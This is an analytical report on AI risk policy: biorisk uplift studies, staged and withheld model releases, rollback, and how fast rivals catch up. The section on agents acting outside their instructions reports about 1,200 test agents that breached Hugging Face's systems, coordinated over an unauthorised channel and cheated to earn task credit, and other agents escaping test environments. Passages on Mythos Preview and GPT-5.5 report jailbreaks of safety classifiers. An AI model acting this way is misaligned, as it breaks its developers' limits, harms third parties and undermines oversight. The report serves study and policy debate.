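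This study covered many tasks but had few participants. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice problems, sometimes with AI and sometimes without, and another 47 people with some programming experience typically did one long task each. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had plenty of time. Even with these weaknesses, an effect of this size is unlikely to be an accident. The volunteers also used models with their ordinary safeguards, and 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting information that could be used for harm as well as good.

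The two trials are compatible if language models are much better at supplying knowledge than at teaching people to work with their hands. A novice who gets a correct answer from a model may still contaminate the sample, and may not know enough to notice when the model is wrong. Earlier results were also mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that studies before 2025 found little or no effect, generally too small to be statistically significant, while a later Anthropic trial found substantial help with planning. Zhang and colleagues note that previous studies often had only eight to ten participants.

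All these results are out of date because models have since improved. The volunteers used models from mid-2025, and SecureBio's dashboard of biology tests shows leading models scoring above experts and still improving in 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Better answers would not necessarily help someone who struggles with the equipment, but better guidance through images and video might, and no trial of comparable size has tested that yet.

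Even a perfect trial would measure only one part of the danger. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* divides the path to a catastrophe into six quantities, including the number of people with both the intent and the resources, the chance that they succeed technically, the chance that the attack then grows into an epidemic, and the number of people who would die. Hong and colleagues' trial provides evidence about technical success, and only for separate steps, since the volunteers did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or link the tasks into one project. If AI made technical success 1.4 times as likely and changed nothing else, the expected number of successful attacks would rise by the same factor. But AI might also encourage more people to try, which a trial with paid volunteers can't measure.

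Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reasonably concludes that the tests do not show that language models let amateurs build biological weapons, but make it plausible enough that Anthropic was largely justified in adding stricter protections. Several developers did the same in 2025 after their own tests could not rule out the danger.

### When a general model operates the narrow tools

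According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which grew out of a meeting of experts, general models make biological misuse easier for people who know little, while specialised tools may extend what skilled people can do. If so, a specialised tool would be dangerous mainly in the hands of an expert, and few experts want to cause a pandemic. A general model that could run the tool for a novice would remove much of that protection.

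Agents can already do a lot of this work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agents in biology, cites evidence that general models such as GPT-5 perform strongly on research tasks when they have suitable tools, and that agents can run biological software on their own. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* describes how a researcher can now give a coding agent a general instruction and let it write, run and debug the program. Until recently, someone without programming skills would have struggled even to install many of these biological tools.

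In Hong and colleagues' trial, volunteers got useful step-by-step instructions from the models for routine work, but often got wrong answers on a task that required detailed analysis of genetic data. Specialised software is good at that kind of analysis. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology-specific systems make fewer such errors, and that their results may not apply once developers build extra tools around the language models.

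It is uncertain how much this increases the danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents could reduce the expertise needed to use biological tools, and that the combined risk could be greater than either risk alone. The Forum is an industry group whose members build the agents, so the warning does not come from a rival, but it is a preliminary assessment rather than a measurement. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much more accessible agents make the tools, or on whether novices or experts gain more. Most evaluators test one system at a time, so they would miss a danger that appears only when someone combines two.

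If the risk comes mainly from combining general systems with narrow tools, building the tools first has a mixed effect. Until a capable general system existed, mostly specialists could use the tools, and the risk from novices would stay low. But the first general agent to reach the public could operate every tool published by then, most of them without safeguards. The delay would reduce this danger only if people used it to protect the tools or to improve DNA screening and other defences. At the current rate of 1.4%, there is little sign that biologists would do so without being pushed.

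By contrast, developers who release general models early can at least make them refuse to run a dangerous tool for a suspicious customer. NTI reports that some companies are limiting how quickly the public gets agents that use biological tools. Developers lose this control when someone runs an open-weight general model on their own computer.

### Agents acting outside their instructions

The two kinds of system differ most in their risk of loss of control. AlphaFold has no goals, so any harm from it comes through a person who uses its results. Agents choose their own intermediate steps, and some made very bad choices in July 2026.

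OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity problems when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised channel, coordinated for days and tried to get credit for their tasks by cheating.

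*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the agents as having escaped OpenAI's control. The loss of control was not catastrophic, since OpenAI regained it. The agents were apparently after the solutions to a test, a much smaller aim than the self-preservation that worries Bengio and colleagues in their work on Scientist AI. But an agent that breaks into another company's computers for a better score is already ignoring the limits its developers set, and a later agent could do the same for a larger goal.

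The inquiry's three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, mostly studying one week of activity, according to the opening statement that beSpacific (2026) reproduced. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Six days is enough to establish what many of the agents did, but probably not why their training had made them do it.

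A single incident also can't show how often agents act like this. Estimating that would require knowing how many agents ran without trouble and how many did something similar unnoticed. There is evidence, though, that the incident was not isolated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had described agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the most serious ones, which would eventually allow people to compare models and see whether the problem is getting better.

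The incident happened during testing inside the company, so keeping general systems in the laboratory until late would not have prevented it. Hassabis's plan might have prevented it, because developers would have built the agents more slowly and understood each step before taking the next. In that case, the slower pace would have helped, rather than the later release or the narrow tools that came first. A closed project could also have had the same accident without anyone outside hearing of it, particularly if the agents had attacked only its own computers.

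The evidence on the two kinds of system, as it stood in late 2026, can be set side by side:

| Risk | Narrow biological tools | General models and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by novices | Probably low while the tools are hard to use | Large help with problems on a computer, small or uncertain help in the laboratory with mid-2025 models |
| Misuse by experts | Some advanced tools of high concern, few with safeguards | Possible help with planning; nearly all leading models have safeguards of uncertain strength |
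| Loss of control | None from a predictor on its own | Real incidents at several companies |
| Main evidence | Expert scoring and a few demonstrations | Small trials, developers' tests and brief investigations |

The second claim therefore holds firmly for loss of control but only partly for misuse. The two columns can't be compared directly, because a red score for a tool and a fourfold gain in accuracy measure different things. A skilled attacker might well prefer a good specialised tool to a chatbot. A policy that funded narrow tools generously for ten years without changing their safeguards could therefore increase the danger from such attackers, even if no general system were ever released.

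## What happened when developers held systems back

Several developers have finished an AI system and then withheld some or all of it from the public, though for months rather than the decade or two that Hassabis had in mind. These decisions are natural experiments because people can study what followed, even though nobody planned them as tests.

The cases in which developers held systems back are rather poor experiments. Only four have a good public record, the developers chose which systems to hold back, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the same systems had been released immediately. Systems that a company built and never mentioned are missing from the record. None of the four led to a catastrophe, before or after release, so they can't show directly whether waiting prevents one. They do show how long it took someone else to produce a similar system, and what people did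 with the time.

### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 was a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any topic, which was new in February 2019. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would publish only a much smaller version and withhold the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI feared people would use the model to mass-produce misleading news, spam, phishing messages and impersonations. It knew other researchers could build their own copies, but expected the delay to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

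In May, OpenAI turned this into a staged release. It had published a model with 124 million parameters in February, and followed it with versions of 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Selected partners got the larger models early to study them. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

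Others soon caught up. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A computer science undergraduate in Munich trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter version, mostly in April and May. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimates that he spent 200 hours and €600–800 on it, with Google donating most of the computing power. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He decided not to publish, according to OpenAI's report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

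Two master's students at Brown University did publish their version of GPT-2 that August. They had never worked on language models before, and the computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that their results were similar to OpenAI's on most of the test datasets. They thought publication would help defenders, because large language models were then the best tool for detecting text written by other language models.

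Anyone could download a rough equivalent about six months after the announcement, but OpenAI still waited another three months before completing its release. By then other developers had released larger models. OpenAI said it kept to its plan so that the field would have an example of a complete staged release.

OpenAI's partners used the nine months for research. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of articles written by GPT-2, and the three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, in order of size. The small difference between the top two made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. Researchers at a Middlebury Institute centre showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda for their cause. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone.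 If one article in a hundred were machine-written and a detector were right 95% of the time about both human and machine text, about five of every six articles it flagged would be human-written.

OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. The delay may have worked, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. The second explanation seems more likely, because the students' version was available from August and no wave of fake news followed.

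Delaying GPT-2's release probably affected other developers more than it affected misuse of the model. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI held back their own large models in the same way. The Allen Institute's chief executive, Oren Etzioni, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, argued that a field hoping to build AGI would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) found that developers restricted access to language models more often after GPT-2, especially large companies with powerful models. They may have done so for safety, but the models were also worth a lot of money by then.

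### The unreleased chatbots of 2022

By the autumn of 2022, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all had chatbots that the public could not freely use. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), Google let consumers try a limited version of its chatbot, LaMDA, through a test app from August 2022, and had planned a full release by the end of the year. When employees asked in December whether the company had missed its chance, its leaders cited the "reputational risk" of a system that could give convincing wrong answers (The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*). Google was therefore protecting its reputation at least as much as the public.

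Anthropic had a reason closer to Hassabis's. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that the company finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept Claude inside the company for more safety testing, partly because he did not want to start a race to build bigger and more dangerous systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, according to NDTV.

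Amodei's restraint delayed the race by at most those three months or so, and perhaps by less. OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside its next model, GPT-4. But in mid-November, according to Inside Retail, rumours of Anthropic's project "galvanized" OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Khaleej Times likewise reports that some OpenAI executives worried that rivals would upstage them and also wanted user feedback to improve GPT-4. They had staff update an unreleased chatbot that used an older model, and this became ChatGPT. Both accounts rely on unnamed people with knowledge of OpenAI.

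If the accounts are right, Claude helped start the race even though Anthropic had not released it. OpenAI was reacting to what it thought Anthropic might do next, and Anthropic had not publicly promised to keep holding Claude back. It is impossible to tell from one case whether such a promise would have calmed OpenAI or persuaded Altman that he had the market to himself.

Google changed its mind after ChatGPT launched. The chatbot's success reportedly set off a "code red" inside the company, and on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after the launch, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA (Fortune (2023)). Bard, Claude and GPT-4 all reached the public in March. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, called the competition "a race to the bottom" and worried that products were appearing before anyone fully understood them.

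Holding Claude back gave Anthropic several more months to test it, and many people who work on AI safety took the decision as a sign that the company meant what it said. Perrigo estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told him "I suspect it was the right thing to do", but added that it was not totally clear-cut.

### AlphaFold 3 in 2024

AlphaFold 3 is the only narrow system among the four. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs described it in *Nature* in May 2024 but did not publish the code or the weights. Scientists could use it for non-commercial work on a free website. The site limited daily predictions and allowed only a short list of small molecules, so they couldn't test a new drug candidate. The companies held the system back mainly for commercial reasons, because Isomorphic Labs wanted to design drugs with it. DeepMind had also consulted outside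 experts about biosecurity and other risks.

More than a thousand researchers signed a letter objecting that they could not properly check or build on the work. DeepMind promised to publish the code within six months. It did so in November and offered the weights to academics who applied.

The paper described the method in considerable detail, and by September both the Chinese company Baidu and the American start-up Chai Discovery had released models that came close to AlphaFold 3 on common tests. In November, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released another, Boltz-1, under a licence that allowed commercial use. So the delay gave Isomorphic Labs a head start of about four months over anyone who wanted to run such a model themselves.

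The restriction would have achieved little as a safety measure, since people could soon download alternatives without applying to anyone. No one has shown that their availability did any harm. But the case suggests that a narrow scientific tool is hard to hold back once its developer has published how it works, and scientists' careers depend on publishing.

### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic held back another model in April 2026, this time publicly and with a plan for using the delay. Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that turned out to be extremely good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

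On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The aim was for defenders to find and fix the worst flaws before attackers had a model that could find them too. This applies differential technological development to one general model, because Anthropic chose who would get access first rather than which kind of AI to develop first.

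The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, confirmed that Mythos Preview was better at cyberattacks than earlier models. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company.

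#### How soon a rival matched it

The institute published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement. GPT-5.5 finished the same attack in two of ten attempts. On separate expert-level security tasks it scored 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a gap within the margin of error (The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). GPT-5.5 was already generally available, as Willison (2026) noted that day. The institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that got past its safeguards on every malicious request the institute tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version.

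The defenders' exclusive head start therefore lasted about three weeks at most. The institute thinks these abilities come from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. If so, any developer with a good enough coding model will soon also have a capable hacking model, even without intending to build one.

In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the network attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). So GPT-5.5 had caught up with the April version of Mythos Preview, but the best model, the newer version, was still private.

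The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that Mythos had much of a lead. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) denies that it finds software flaws better than other models. The institute's network test doesn't settle this, because breaking into a simulated company is different from finding unknown flaws in real code. Mozilla's experience is evidence against his claim. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had found in an earlier version. However, Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

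#### How many flaws defenders fixed

On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the partners' software and other important systems. It did not say how many the partners had fixed. It gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain:

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Serious flaws in open-source software |
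|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real and confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked reports | 530 |
| Known to have a fix | 75 |

Six weeks after the launch, maintainers had fixed about 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. Anthropic expected many more fixes soon, because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. It also thought it had missed some unannounced fixes. But it admitted that the maintainers were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

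The later figures are not much better. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's public records after nearly five months, when it had 26,153 findings of all severities. Anthropic's ledger listed 202 as fixed and its dashboard showed 421, a difference Garrity could not reconcile. Even 421 is only 1.6% of the total. Many of the other findings may be unimportant or wrong, because maintainers rated as serious only 51% of the flaws they had assessed, while Claude rated 92% of the same flaws as serious. These numbers come from Anthropic, though Garrity's employer has an interest in the subject because it sells information about software flaws.

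Most open-source defenders apparently lacked people to check reports, write fixes and get users to install them, rather than access to a better model. Anthropic reported that companies had used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That was much faster than the open-source work, and Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code rather than waiting for volunteers.

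#### What else the delay bought

In May, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing a model like Mythos. On 9 June it released such a model to the public as Claude Fable 5, saying that the safeguards were now ready. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly the company's position had changed. The delay lasted nine weeks, so a flaw that Anthropic reported on the day it announced Mythos Preview still had almost four weeks of its 90 days left.

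Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When they detect one about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for defeating the system, and over 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, though the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on these safeguards in the month before the launch. The safeguards are probably the best result of the delay, and unlike the software fixes, they depended only on Anthropic's own work.

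Safety may not have been the only motive. The Decoder mentions the suspicion that Anthropic was short of computing power. Fable 5's launch terms partly fit that suspicion, since Anthropic planned to remove the model from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks and keep it out until it had more capacity. A delay caused by a chip shortage would have given defenders the same nine weeks, but it would be weaker evidence of how a company behaves when waiting is expensive.

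### Rivals matched every system before the wait was over

In all four cases, someone else released a comparable system before the developer had finished waiting:

| System | How long the developer waited | First comparable system from someone else |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | 9 months | OpenGPT-2, after about 6 months |
| Claude, first version | About 8 months | ChatGPT, after about 3 months |
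| AlphaFold 3's code | 6 months | Baidu's and Chai Discovery's models, within about 4 months |
| Mythos-class models | 9 weeks | GPT-5.5, within about 3 weeks |

The waits are not strictly comparable, because Claude's is counted from the end of training and the others from a public announcement. A rival's release may also have ended some of them, since there was less point in keeping Claude private once ChatGPT was widely used. People remember these four cases because something interesting happened, so they are poor evidence of how fast rivals catch up on average.

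Still, in the worked example earlier, delay helped only if the chance of a more dangerous rival arriving first stayed below a threshold. In the cases here, a rival arrived first every time, though it was not always more dangerous. The Brown students' GPT-2 did no obvious harm, and OpenAI put safeguards on GPT-5.5. But a developer that plans to wait alone for years should expect a rival to arrive long before the wait is over.

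### The case for releasing early and in steps

Some people conclude that developers should release systems early, in small steps. OpenAI argued in May 2019 that staged release gives people time to examine each model and discuss its effects, and lets the developer see what happens before taking the next step. Hassabis made several of the same points in his interview with Abram.

Part of the argument is that use reveals what internal testing misses. GPT-2 is an example. In February 2019 OpenAI listed the helpful tools it could foresee, such as writing assistants, chatbots, translation and speech recognition. Programming was not on the list, yet by July an outside developer had turned GPT-2 into a tool that completes code. Coding later became one of the most valuable things language models do, and it was also the skill that made Mythos Preview dangerous.

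Public use seems most necessary for learning what ordinary people will do with a system, and less necessary for finding out how an expert could abuse it. Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government acted on a report by Amazon researchers who had got round one of the system's safeguards. This is weaker evidence for public release than it looks, because the people who found the problem were specialists, as were the government testers who broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. A developer could give such people access without giving it to everyone. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests that a neutral "staged release board" should choose the early testers, so that they need not fear losing access if they publish something unflattering.

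Advocates of early release also think that society adjusts better in steps, and the events of 2022 support them. The public learned nothing from Claude while Anthropic kept it in-house, but ChatGPT, as Perrigo puts it, "woke regulators up" to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years. He testified before the US Senate in July 2023. GPT-2's staged release gave researchers nine months, but there is little sign that the rest of society used that time to prepare.

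The steps have to be slow enough for people to keep up, though, and competition sets their speed. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then improved faster than the trend predicted. Even at a doubling time of 4.7 months, Anthropic's nine-week delay is less than half of one doubling. The open-source maintainers who asked for fewer reports were already falling behind on flaws reported by a single company.

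The last part of the argument is that holding systems back creates a capability overhang. The events of 2022 look very much like an example. Three companies had unreleased chatbots, and once OpenAI released its own, the other two followed within about four months. If the companies had released weaker versions along the way, the public would have been introduced to chatbots more gradually and Google might have had less reason to panic.

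That overhang, however, had built up for only a year or two. No developer has tried keeping its work closed for ten or twenty years, so no one has observed the much larger shock that Hassabis feared, though it is a reasonable inference.

Early release does not get rid of overhang either. The AI Security Institute let each model read and write up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt at its network attack, and results were still improving at that limit. Someone with a bigger budget could therefore get more out of a model that was already public. A developer can also reduce the shock of an overhang by describing it. Anthropic publicly described what Mythos Preview could do, and says many organisations then began checking their own code with models already on sale.

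### Taking a release back

Releasing a system in steps is much safer if the developer can reverse a step. Anthropic had to do this almost immediately. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

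Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was slight, because several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The episode showed that a company can withdraw a very capable model worldwide within days, repair its safeguards and bring it back, though it may have been an overreaction and certainly inconvenienced customers.

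This was possible because Fable 5 runs on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take back the copies people have downloaded. OpenAI published the weights of each GPT-2 model, so if the 774-million-parameter version had turned out to be dangerous, the company could have cancelled the next release but not recalled that one. Solaiman notes that restricting downloads to approved people isn't reliable either, since they may pass the files on. In 2022 Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, starting with a version on its own servers, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

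Hosting a model protects it only partly. Other developers can collect its answers and train their own models on them, a form of copying that Fable 5's classifiers are also designed to block. The model's developer cannot take back what users have already learned from it, but can watch for misuse and respond.

The case for early, gradual release is therefore much stronger for a hosted chatbot than for a model that anyone can download. This is a problem for a plan that puts narrow tools first, because the earlier audits found that many advanced biological tools are open source. Their developers can't withdraw the weights after seeing how people use them, so they have to judge the danger correctly before release.

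## How fast capabilities and use spread

"Diffusion" can mean either catch-up, in which other developers learn to build what the leader has built, or adoption, in which people, firms and public bodies start to use AI. A rival can match a model within months even if hardly anyone uses either one, and a product can reach hundreds of millions of people while only one company knows how to make it.

### How far behind the followers are

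Rivals matched all four withheld systems within months, but four memorable cases can't show how long rivals typically take. Several organisations now measure this lag regularly.

Epoch AI estimates that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best model of any kind. It compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. For each day, its researchers found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than the best open-weight model released so far. To allow for uncertainty, they re-estimated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This threshold favours the open-weight model, and the lag is six months if that model must have the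 higher score outright.

Epoch AI also used the index to compare countries, and found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. This lag overlaps a good deal with the lag for open-weight models, because many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese.

Government testers run their own evaluations. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was roughly as capable as an American model from the previous December. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) concentrates on hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and tested the models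 against simulated company networks. Epoch AI also has a hacking index, and its *Open-weight models* lists a result from October.

| Measured by | Models and ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, overall, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, overall, since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
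| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

In UK AISI's hacking tests, open-weight models had lagged by six to ten months for most of 2025, so they seem to have narrowed the gap. But GLM-5.2 matched models from before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were both big jumps, and UK AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will soon repeat those jumps.

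Headlines tend to make the lag look shorter than these tests do. In May 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models at hacking, the ability Amodei had been discussing. Similarly, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a public test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On Epoch AI's broader hacking index, however,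 it was more than half a year behind.

Even the careful figures probably understate the gap between laboratories. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't prepare for, and that the leading companies don't always release their best models. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If Hassabis is right that public systems trail those inside the American laboratories by three to six months, a public lag of four months means the laboratories are seven to ten months apart. Some of the apparent catching up would then be due to the leaders delaying releases for testing.

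### What the same ability costs a few months later

Followers also make an ability cheaper. UK AISI compared prices for two pairs of models on security tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, about 45 times less. The drop was much smaller in the other pair, from $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 to $6.12 for GLM-5.2, released four months later. These are advertised prices, and tasks that both models always solve are probably the easier ones. DeepSeek's model did worse than Opus 4.5 on the long simulated attack, so it is not a cheaper substitute for every task.

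Capabilities also spread to models small enough to run at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models that were at most a year old. Someone who runs a model this way doesn't need an account with any company, and no company can see what they ask it.

### How followers catch up

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives published research as one reason companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay so close to them. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although little information was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories produced their own within months, some using several times less computing power for training. Simply knowing that something can be done helps,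 because a laboratory will then put far more effort into doing it.

Researchers who change jobs take methods with them, but Epoch AI doubts that this helps trailing companies much, because researchers move in both directions and the richest companies can pay the most. Even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would have to train a new model, which might take three months. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in three weeks, too fast for copying, so OpenAI must already have been working on similar lines.

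Followers can also train their models on a rival's outputs, a practice loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of Claude's text, and about 4 billion tokens have been enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 to other models. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' outputs.

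Distillation works best for narrow skills. When developers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on R1's outputs, it scored 84% on competition mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97%. On graduate-level science questions it scored 34%, compared with R1's 72% and about 25% for guessing. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation makes a follower's computing power several times more effective across all abilities, and much more effective than that if the follower cares about only one. Someone who wants a model for one harmful purpose may therefore need to copy much less than a company that wants a good general assistant.

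Interconnects argues that distillation explains less than people suppose. Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's gains to much more reinforcement learning on more varied tasks, and a company can't copy the software for that training from a chatbot's answers. It may be able to buy some of that software, since American data companies reportedly sell such training tasks to Chinese laboratories.

Theft would spread capabilities fastest, because copying a model's weights would cut the thief's lag behind the developer to almost nothing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says that American companies are far from able to stop a determined state from stealing model weights.

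A shortage of chips works against this spread. Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases, but expects to take 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) argued that US chip controls had already failed, since DeepSeek built advanced models despite them. Both could be right, because chip controls may slow Chinese companies while copying speeds them up.

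### What a lead buys

If the leader stops and the followers continue at the same speed, they catch up after a period equal to the leader's head start, so holding back gains at most that much time. On the 2026 figures, that is roughly four to eight months, or perhaps ten between the laboratories themselves, compared with the ten or twenty years Hassabis wanted.

But the followers may slow down too, because some of their speed comes from the leader. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (Tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through means such as distillation, smuggled chips and spying. Tilmanr and Schaeffer think people should ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down.

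A small calculation helps here. Let h be the share of the followers' speed that would remain if the leader stopped completely. They would then need m/h months to draw level. Now suppose the leader only slows, to a fraction s of its old pace. The followers move at h + (1 − h)s and so gain h(1 − s) on the leader every month. They draw level after

m / [h(1 − s)] months

By then the leader is (1 − s) times that long behind where it would have been, which is again m/h. So a gentle slowdown lasts longer than a full stop but buys the same total delay:

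| Lag (m) | All homegrown (h = 1) | Half (h = 0.5) | A quarter (h = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |

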